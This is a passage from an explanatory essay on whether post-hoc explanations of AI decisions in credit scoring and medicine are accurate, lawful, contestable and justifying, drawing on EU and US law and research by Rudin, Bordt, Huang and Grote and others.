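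Article 86 of the AI Act is less specific about the model, entitling people to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. If a loan officer refused the applicant after seeing the score of −2.2 and holding an interview, the explanation would have to cover both. It is unclear whether the lender could say only that the score was below the pass mark or would have to explain the score. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so many refused borrowers will have to rely on the GDPR or the directive.

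The start date of Article 86 is also uncertain. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that EU amendments to the Act, published on 24 July 2026, delayed the obligations for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those obligations are in Chapter III of the Act, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. If the delay covers only Chapter III, the right to an explanation formally began in August 2026. But that right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are also in Chapter III, so a lender could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk yet.

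### Colorado's data duty and the Federal Reserve's warning

Colorado's amended AI law will require banks to disclose the use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or account, and let them correct inaccuracies (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*).

This would help the applicant whose income a clerk mistyped as −0.5 instead of 0.7, because the wrong figure would be among the data even if income had been a minor factor that a federal notice could omit. The list would also include the postcode. But it wouldn't show how much each item counted, and an applicant would struggle to find the important entries among the 79 features of a model like the Taiwanese credit-card one. Such a list is stable under reruns and retraining as long as the inputs stay the same, because it doesn't describe how the model used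 them.

The Federal Reserve, which supervises many US banks, warned in November that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A notice that gives "rental history" as the reason for a refusal can look harmless and be accurate without revealing whether rental history tracks a protected attribute. PYMNTS adds that if a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must identify the company that supplied it. The applicant can then check the record for errors, but would need data on many other applicants to tell whether it acted as a proxy.

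### Whether the law requires tests of stability or leakage

Neither Regulation B nor the three European provisions require a lender to test its explanations for stability, and Crosman's summary of the Colorado law doesn't mention such a test. But the duty to be accurate implies a limited test. A lender that gives only the main reason, and uses a small random sample of past applicants as the reference, will send some applicants the wrong reason. It can't know how often this happens without rerunning the method or calculating the error. The Court's phrase "actually applied" supports the same conclusion in Europe.

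An explanation can be accurate without having the other kinds of stability. The applicants with incomes of −0.5 and −0.35 had different main reasons for refusal, and the lender has to tell each of them the correct one. After retraining, the notice has to describe the model that made the decision, even if the reasons under the previous model were different. The risks the directive mentions are those of processing the data, so it would be a stretch to read it as requiring a lender to warn borrowers that an explanation is unstable.

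Rules about checking models don't clearly fill the gap. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but that requirement covers how the systems perform, not explanations of their outputs. In April 2026, US banking regulators revised their guidance on managing the risks of models. Better Markets points out that the new version excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover a language model that writes a bank's reasons for refusal.

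None of the provisions requires a test of attribute leakage either, and a duty to disclose can make leakage harder to prevent. If postcode was a principal reason for the decision, a US lender has to name it, even though someone else who reads the letter may be able to guess the applicant's ethnicity from it. The European right to know which data a company used has the same effect.

Testing for leakage or proxies also requires records of people's protected attributes, which EU law restricts. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendments extended the legal basis for using personal data to detect certain biases. This extension makes some audits easier to run lawfully but doesn't require anyone to run them.

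European law does bear on one kind of leakage, where an explanation reveals information about the person used as the reference. Suppose the lender compares the refused applicant with the single approved person from the better-rated neighbourhood and reports contributions of −0.6, −0.4 and −2.0. An applicant who knows the formula can work out that the other person has an income of −0.2, no debt above the average and a postcode index of 1.2. The Court's ruling also covers other people's personal data. If a company believes its explanation would reveal such data, it must submit them to an authority or court, which balances the rights and interests involved. Using the average of many approved applicants as the reference would avoid most of the problem.

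## Whether a post-hoc explanation can justify a decision

An accurate notice tells the refused applicant how the decision came about, but it doesn't follow that the decision was right. There are three things that someone might use an explanation to justify:

- a user's belief that the output is correct, such as a loan officer's belief that the applicant won't repay
- the decision towards the person affected, such as the refusal
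- the institution's use of the system to decide about everyone who applies

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) reserve the word "justification" for the institution's use of the system. Developers and institutions have to defend that use, mostly with evidence about the model's overall record. Someone who contests a single decision usually has to find the error themselves, using whatever information the institution provides.

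### A surname and a diagnosis

Suppose a lender scores applicants by 2 × income − debt and deducts one point from anyone with a certain surname. An applicant with an income of 0.5 and a debt of 0.3 would score 0.7 without the deduction but scores −0.3 with it, so the lender refuses the loan. The explanation gives the surname as the reason. It is exact, and it stays the same when the lender reruns the method or the applicant's income changes slightly.

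This explanation is no reason to believe that the applicant won't repay. The lender might have based the deduction on 3,000 past borrowers with that surname or on only three, two of whom defaulted. The surname's contribution would be −1.0 either way.

The explanation doesn't justify the refusal either. If lenders shouldn't judge people by their surnames, the explanation shows that the refusal was wrong, because the applicant would have received the loan without the deduction for their surname. It also casts doubt on the lender's use of the model, although it can't show how many other people lost a loan because of the deduction.

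An explanation can therefore count against a decision more easily than it can support one. If a single unacceptable reason made the difference, the refusal was unjustified. To defend the refusal, the lender would need to show that the recorded facts were correct and that the rule was reasonable, and a list of contributions shows neither.

Suppose a hospital uses a diagnostic model that gives no explanations but, in careful tests, detected 95% of cases of a disease and correctly cleared 95% of healthy people. If 10% of patients have the disease, the model correctly flags 95 out of every 1,000 patients and wrongly flags 45, so a positive result is right 68% of the time. If only 1% have the disease, a positive result is right 16% of the time. The doctor needs these figures to know how much to trust the result, and an explanation of one patient's output wouldn't contain them.

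A 68% chance may be enough to justify a further scan for the patient, but not major surgery. The test results can largely justify the hospital's use of the model, provided that its patients resemble those in the tests.

The philosopher Alex John London defended this kind of reliance in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for mood disorders even though its mechanism is still uncertain. London argues that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, verified accuracy can matter more than an explanation.

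Test results can mislead, however, if the model relies on a pattern that won't hold elsewhere. Rudin describes a neural network that used the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine rather than anything about the patient. Such a model could do well at one hospital and fail at another. Rudin, a critic of post-hoc explanations, says that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the problem. That may be optimistic, since people shown explanations often failed to recognise a signal they hadn't been told about.

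An explanation can also show that a generally accurate model is probably wrong about a particular person. In an example from Huang and Grote, a model predicts that a vegan patient is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation is that he would not be at high risk if he weren't vegan. The pattern is plausible because vegan diets often contain less iron. But this patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause a buildup of iron in the body, so he has good reason to think the pattern doesn't apply to him. Without the explanation, he might not have known that his diet affected the prediction.

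### Explanations from an opponent

Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations fail when the person who provides the explanation and the person who receives it want different things. The argument has four premises:

1. The provider's interests conflict with the recipient's.
2. Many different explanations fit the same decision.
3. The provider can choose among them.
4. An examiner with enough access to check the explanations could test the decisions directly.

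The lender and the surname applicant have a clear conflict of interest when the applicant wants to challenge the lender. The conflict is weaker when an applicant wants to know how to qualify next time, because the lender profits from customers who repay. Bordt and colleagues point out that people in a long relationship have a reason to explain themselves truthfully, because a false explanation makes others trust them less. An applicant may receive only one letter from the lender, but a regulator could read thousands, which may give the lender a similar reason to be truthful.

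There is good evidence that many explanations fit one decision. In the German credit data, which have 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. They also trained one classifier on real breast cancer diagnoses and another on randomly assigned diagnoses. The two classifiers' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart, although the first classifier was 96% accurate and the second only 36%. This is direct evidence that a plausible-looking explanation can't justify believing that the output is correct.

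They conclude that complicated models have no "unique, true reason" for a decision. But even a simple model can have several true explanations. The original loan formula is simple enough for anyone to read, and its counterfactuals were all true. The applicant is at a disadvantage because they see only the explanation the lender selected, while someone who has the whole formula can work out the others.

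The lender can influence the explanation through its choice of method, settings, reference and model. In one constructed example with two groups of people, Bordt and colleagues changed the reference from one group to everyone, and almost all of the attribution moved from one feature to another. Changing the reference can reorder the reasons even when every calculation is correct, as in the earlier loan formula.

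A natural reply is to fix the method and reference in advance. A regulator could require every lender to use SHAP, with the average applicant at the pass mark as the reference, and specify how to fill in missing features. Lenders could then no longer pick the most convenient explanation after seeing an application. The choice of method and reference would be partly arbitrary, but so is an appeal deadline, and people can accept an arbitrary rule that applies to everyone.

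A lender could still pick a model whose explanations suit it. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on diabetes data. The two agreed on 94% of predictions, but their explanations could differ even when their predictions matched. The lender could also change the SHAP values by altering how its model scores unrealistic applications that no real customer would submit. Bordt and colleagues doubt that even an examiner with the source code and training data could show that a particular choice of model was inappropriate. The regulator would therefore have to prescribe the procedure for selecting a model too, or at least require lenders to record the models they rejected.

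A rule fixed in advance can also be bad. If it requires disclosing only the main reason for a decision, applicants may never learn that their surname, the second most important reason, changed the outcome.

The fourth premise is convincing for examiners. Someone who can run the model can change the surname and see whether the decision changes, without relying on the lender's explanation. Bordt and colleagues infer that "once we have querying access, the explanations are useless". But applicants usually don't have that access. An examiner could check a sample of letters to give applicants better reason to rely on theirs, much as auditors check accounts for shareholders who can't inspect the company themselves.

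The argument therefore gives applicants good reason not to accept an explanation just because the lender vouches for it, but less reason to dismiss one that an independent party has checked.

### Whether an explanation is enough to contest a decision

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that post-hoc explanations can't support a genuine challenge to a decision. To contest it, people must be able to examine the reasoning behind it and identify where they disagree. Leonelli holds that a LIME or SHAP explanation has no formal relationship to that reasoning, so anyone who disputes the explanation is disputing only an approximation of the model.

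Leonelli's objection is too strong. Exact SHAP values follow mathematically from the model's outputs, and someone can check a counterfactual explanation by running the model. The surname applicant needs to know only that the same application with a different surname would have succeeded, not how the model reached its score. The objection is more persuasive for a poorly fitting LIME approximation or a language model's written reason, because either may be wrong about the case.

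Leonelli's proposed alternative, the Glassbox Framework, is meant for systems that use language models. Experts first specify a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others. A language model extracts the facts from an application, and the network is used to calculate the conclusion. An applicant for a benefit could then challenge a particular link in the network. Leonelli acknowledges that nobody has solved how to translate ordinary language into the network's variables. If the language model misreads a payslip, the conclusion will be based on the wrong income even if the calculation is correct.

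Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactual explanations. They think the right counterfactual can provide enough evidence to start a review of a decision, which requires less evidence than overturning it. "You would have received the loan with a different surname" is a strong example if surnames are an unacceptable basis for the decision.

That counterfactual is hard to get. Lenders usually look for changes that an applicant could make, such as earning more, but the changes that reveal discrimination mostly involve things people can't easily change. Huang and Grote also warn that a decision-maker can select counterfactuals that serve its own interests. Checking every possibility would prevent this, but the number of tests grows quickly because characteristics have to be tested in combination. If a model rejects anyone who isn't a white man, changing only a candidate's race or only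 their sex might make no difference. Testing every combination of three such characteristics, with one alternative for each, takes 7 counterfactuals, and testing ten characteristics takes 1,023.

Huang and Grote propose that applicants should be able to try a limited number of changes themselves, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the model. The limit would protect other people's data and make it harder to reconstruct the model. But an applicant could run out of attempts before finding the change that mattered.

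In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), Freiesleben, Meding and König reach a more pessimistic conclusion about a different complaint, that the decision was inaccurate. Suppose a counterfactual explanation shows that the lender refuses one applicant but would approve someone almost identical. If the two ought to receive the same decision, the lender is wrong about one of them, but the mistake might be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for LIME and for Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the model's decision nearly always stays the same. Even when the applicant's intuition about the case is correct, its conflict with the explanation shows only that the model is wrong about the applicant or someone similar.

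They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing the decision by the lender's own standards. One is incorrect data, such as the mistyped income. (Huang and Grote add that showing people their records would be much easier than hoping a counterfactual reveals the error.) Another is relevant information that the model never received. A student accused of cheating, for example, could produce early drafts of the essay.

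The remaining kind is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose a fraction r of the models that the lender could have trained would refuse the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the probability of a randomly chosen model being wrong is at least

$$\min(r,\ 1-r)$$

The correct decision must be either refusal or approval, so the models that give the other decision are wrong. If 10 of 25 models refuse and 15 approve, at least 40% of the 25 are wrong.

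The bound is less useful to an individual applicant than it may appear, because it is 4% whether one model refuses and 24 approve or 24 refuse and one approves. An applicant refused by the only model that would refuse has a much better case than one refused by a model that agrees with almost all the others. The lender should therefore disclose how many models approve and how many refuse, as well as the bound.

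These results don't conflict with Huang and Grote's point about the surname. Freiesleben and colleagues consider whether decisions meet the lender's own standards. A refusal based on a surname might meet those standards if the surname predicts default. The applicant objects to the standard itself, so the refusal can be wrong even if the prediction is accurate.

### Rudin's case for readable models

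Rudin would avoid many of these disputes by using models that people can read. The argument that a perfect explanation could replace the model works against a simpler model meant to imitate the original for every input, but not against every statement about a single decision. For example, "You would have received the loan with an income of 0.6" is entirely true of the refused applicant, although nobody could use it to replace the loan formula.

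Rudin has a separate objection that applies even if the explanation is accurate. People often need to combine a model's output with facts it never received. COMPAS scores don't account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects many judges don't know this. With a readable model, a judge could see what was missing.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes in some high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require companies to report how well readable models perform on the same task.

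Rudin claims only that accuracy and readability don't necessarily trade off, so one dataset on which a black box does better wouldn't refute the claim. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Readable models turned out to be just as accurate, and one won a prize. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data and improve accuracy considerably.

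Rudin offers a general reason to expect such results. If many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one is likely to be readable. A lender with enough models to choose a convenient explanation may therefore also have a readable alternative. But this is a conjecture about what usually happens, and someone still has to find the readable model.

The evidence since then is mixed:

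- *Large losses on some data.* *XNNTab* (2025) compared models on seven datasets using macro F1, which averages F1 scores over the classes. The better of a logistic regression and a decision tree scored between 0.015 and 0.19 below XGBoost, a boosted-tree method. XNNTab, a neural network designed to be interpretable, came within 0.02 of XGBoost or did better on six of the seven.
- *A small loss with inspectable weights.* *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) tested a method that predicts from weighted past cases. On 55 datasets its best version averaged 82.87% accuracy, compared with 83.33% for the strongest version of the model it was based on.
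- *No best readable method.* Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared readable methods with one another on 216 datasets. For yes/no predictions, no method was consistently best. A lender that tries only one can't conclude that readable models are inaccurate.
- *Conflicting earlier studies.* *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a study of 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which black boxes were somewhat more accurate, and a study of policy decisions that found no direct trade-off.

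Black-box models have also improved. The leading entries in *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, included boosted trees and neural networks that were built for each dataset. *TabAbax* (2026) reports newer results for 99 methods on 51 datasets. One model, Kumo-Tabular, won about 95% of its comparisons. A win can be tiny, so this figure doesn't show how much accuracy a lender would lose by using a readable model. But because black boxes have improved, a lender choosing a model now can't settle the question with Rudin's comparisons from 2018.

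Some readable models are easier to read than others. The weights in the method based on past cases show which cases influenced a prediction, but a neural network determines which cases count as similar. John (2025) warns in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that different additive models can make the same predictions. If each person's bank deposits equal their income, 2 × income gives the same scores as 3 × income − deposits. Someone reading the second formula might conclude that saving money makes people less likely to repay.

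### What refused applicants learn from explanations

John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, tested whether people can use these kinds of explanation. In France, 400 people imagined that an algorithm had refused them a €1,500 loan. One of four equal groups received no explanation, and another saw the full points system of a logistic regression. The third received SHAP values for a neural network's decision, and the fourth received counterfactual explanations for a neural network's decision.

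Participants answered two questions on each of three topics: whether a fact had counted for or against them, how to improve their application, and what other changes would do. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of two, followed by how strongly participants agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that they could change their application to get the loan.

| Explanation | For or against | Improving the application | Other changes | Believed they could get the loan |
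|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.06 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 3.97 |
| Points system | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.22 | 4.84 |
| SHAP | 1.52 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 4.46 |
| Counterfactuals | 1.16 | 1.05 | 0.56 | 4.86 |

SHAP made people more confident that they could improve their application but hardly better at choosing how. People with the points system did best on both kinds of prediction, partly because of the questions asked. The counterfactuals covered only the size and length of the loan, while the questions about other changes were about property and past loans. People with the points system could look up the answers to all of them.

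The experiment also shows that a readable rule can be hard to justify. The correct way to improve the application was to ask for €3,500 instead of €1,500, although most people would expect a larger loan to be harder to get. The points system showed applicants that the algorithm favoured a larger loan, but gave them no reason to think this was right.

### The defence of explanations in medicine

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that explanations can be useful to doctors even when they only approximate the model, and answers four objections.

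Critics say that an approximation gives doctors only an illusion of understanding. Hatherley and colleagues reply that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input. This kind of understanding is useful, and researchers can test for it. But the French experiment found no such benefit from SHAP, so a hospital can't assume that its explanations will help its doctors.

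Another objection is that explanations contain too little information to justify anything. A highlighted region of an X-ray shows where the model found evidence but not why that evidence indicates disease. Even a complete account of how the model reached its diagnosis wouldn't show that the diagnosis was correct. Hatherley and colleagues largely accept this. They suggest combining the explanation with information about who designed the system, how reliable it is and where it is known to fail. Together these could justify a doctor's decision, but the justification would come mostly from the evidence of reliability. The explanation would mainly help the doctor notice patients to whom that evidence might not apply, such as the man with thalassaemia.

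Critics also doubt that explanations help people decide when to rely on a model. In some studies, explanations with no real content produced levels of trust similar to those produced by real ones. But Hatherley and colleagues point to an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the system highlighted parts of the X-ray than when they had the black box alone. With the highlighting, experts were more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones.

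Both of those effects matter. Suppose a model gives yes/no diagnoses and is right with probability a. A doctor follows its correct diagnoses with probability f and overrules its wrong ones with probability o. The accuracy of the doctor and model together is

$$af + (1-a)o$$

If the model is right in 90% of cases (a = 0.90), and doctors accept 95% of its correct outputs (f = 0.95) and correct 30% of its wrong ones (o = 0.30), they reach the right decision in 88.5% of cases, which is worse than the model alone. If explanations raise f to 0.98 and o to 0.50, that figure rises to 93.2%. An explanation that only made doctors more sceptical could raise o but lower f. With a model this accurate, each percentage point lost from f cancels out nine points gained in o.

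The last objection is that explanations can make decisions less safe. Some studies found that explanations made people more likely to follow a computer without checking, and in one study, teams did worse with explanations than without them. Hatherley and colleagues reply that human explanations can also be biased and encourage overconfidence. They also suggest remedies, such as requiring doctors to make their own judgement before seeing the model's recommendation. The comparison with humans doesn't show that explanations improve care, and the remedies take time, so a hospital would still need to measure the overall effect.

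This defence conflicts less with Bordt and colleagues' argument than the titles suggest. Bordt and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations can be useful when everyone shares a goal, and give medical decision support as an example. But the same explanation can also be used where goals conflict. A highlighted X-ray may help a doctor and patient who both want the right diagnosis, and later become evidence in a lawsuit between them.

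### Human reasons and a double standard

Hatherley and colleagues also draw a comparison with human experts. We rely on doctors' explanations even though they often don't match the mental process that led to the judgement. Zerilli and colleagues asked in 2019 whether critics of opaque algorithms were applying a double standard. People can't inspect a loan officer's brain either, and usually settle for reasons that make the decision understandable.

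A reason can justify a decision even if the decision was made for a different reason. Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who rejects an upgrade because it would threaten the manager's own role, but says that there is no budget. If there really is no budget, the rejection is justified, but the stated reason is a poor guide for the staff, because finding the money wouldn't change the manager's mind. Similarly, a concealed bankruptcy could justify refusing the applicant whose surname counted against them, but if they were told only about the bankruptcy, they wouldn't learn that their surname would count against them next time.

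Anyone who demands a complete account of how a model works but accepts a single sentence from a loan officer can fairly be accused of a double standard. That doesn't show that the single sentence is good enough, since we could also demand more from loan officers. The two cases also differ in relevant ways. An applicant can give a loan officer new information or ask follow-up questions. One model may also decide tens of thousands of cases, so a hidden bias in it can do more harm than the same bias in one officer.

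A model is also much easier to test than a loan officer. An auditor can run the same application through the model under two different surnames and compare the results, whereas a loan officer who has already seen the application can't judge it afresh. It seems reasonable to expect more evidence about a system when that evidence is easy to collect.

### Whether people are owed an explanation

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people need explanations for *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and adapt their behaviour to the rules. Self-advocacy matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't choose to avoid. Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to both causal and normative explanations based on an institution's rules, and that the burden of providing them is tolerable.

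Post-hoc explanations can show at most what caused a decision. Justifying the decision also requires a normative explanation, and there may be no acceptable one for the surname deduction. The lender could give a better one for counting debt, because people with large debts have less money left for repayments.

Karlan and Kugelberg reply in *No right to an explanation* that there is no such right in most cases, or for most kinds of explanation. Other critics cited by Huang and Grote would rather have independent institutions check that systems are safe, as regulators do with medicines. Huang and Grote object that this leaves individuals with no active role. The surname applicant can learn from a certificate that the model is accurate on average, but gets nothing to use in an appeal.

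Public bodies may have to justify more than their individual decisions. According to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them. An agency could satisfy every applicant with a correct counterfactual and still fall short of this if the public couldn't find out how it used the system.

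### What remains in dispute

Neither side thinks that an explanation alone proves an output correct. Hatherley and colleagues want explanations used alongside human oversight and evidence of reliability, and Bordt and colleagues accept that explanations can help find faults in a model. Rudin has never encountered a high-stakes task that requires a black box, but she allows that one might exist. She also accepts that readable models often take more work.

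Several of the remaining disagreements are empirical. A lender can measure how much accuracy it would lose by using the best readable model it can find, and a hospital can measure whether explanations help its doctors catch more errors than they cause. Researchers could also test whether explanations help people overturn wrong decisions. John-Mathews tested whether participants understood a refusal, but didn't follow anyone through an appeal.

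Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the measurements. People can know exactly how well surnames predict default and still disagree about whether a lender may use them. They can also disagree about whether the lender owes a refused applicant a reason when the refusal was correct and nothing the applicant could do would change it.

Assessing Rudin's proposed ban takes both testing and a value judgment. Suppose a black-box diagnostic model is right about 95 patients in 100 and a readable one is right about 93. Testing can establish those figures, but someone has to decide whether to accept two more wrong diagnoses in every 100 for a model whose reasoning doctors and patients can follow. London's argument favours the black box in this case. Vredenburgh's doesn't settle it, because it requires explanations only when the burden of providing them is tolerable, and people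 may disagree about whether two more wrong diagnoses in every 100 are tolerable.
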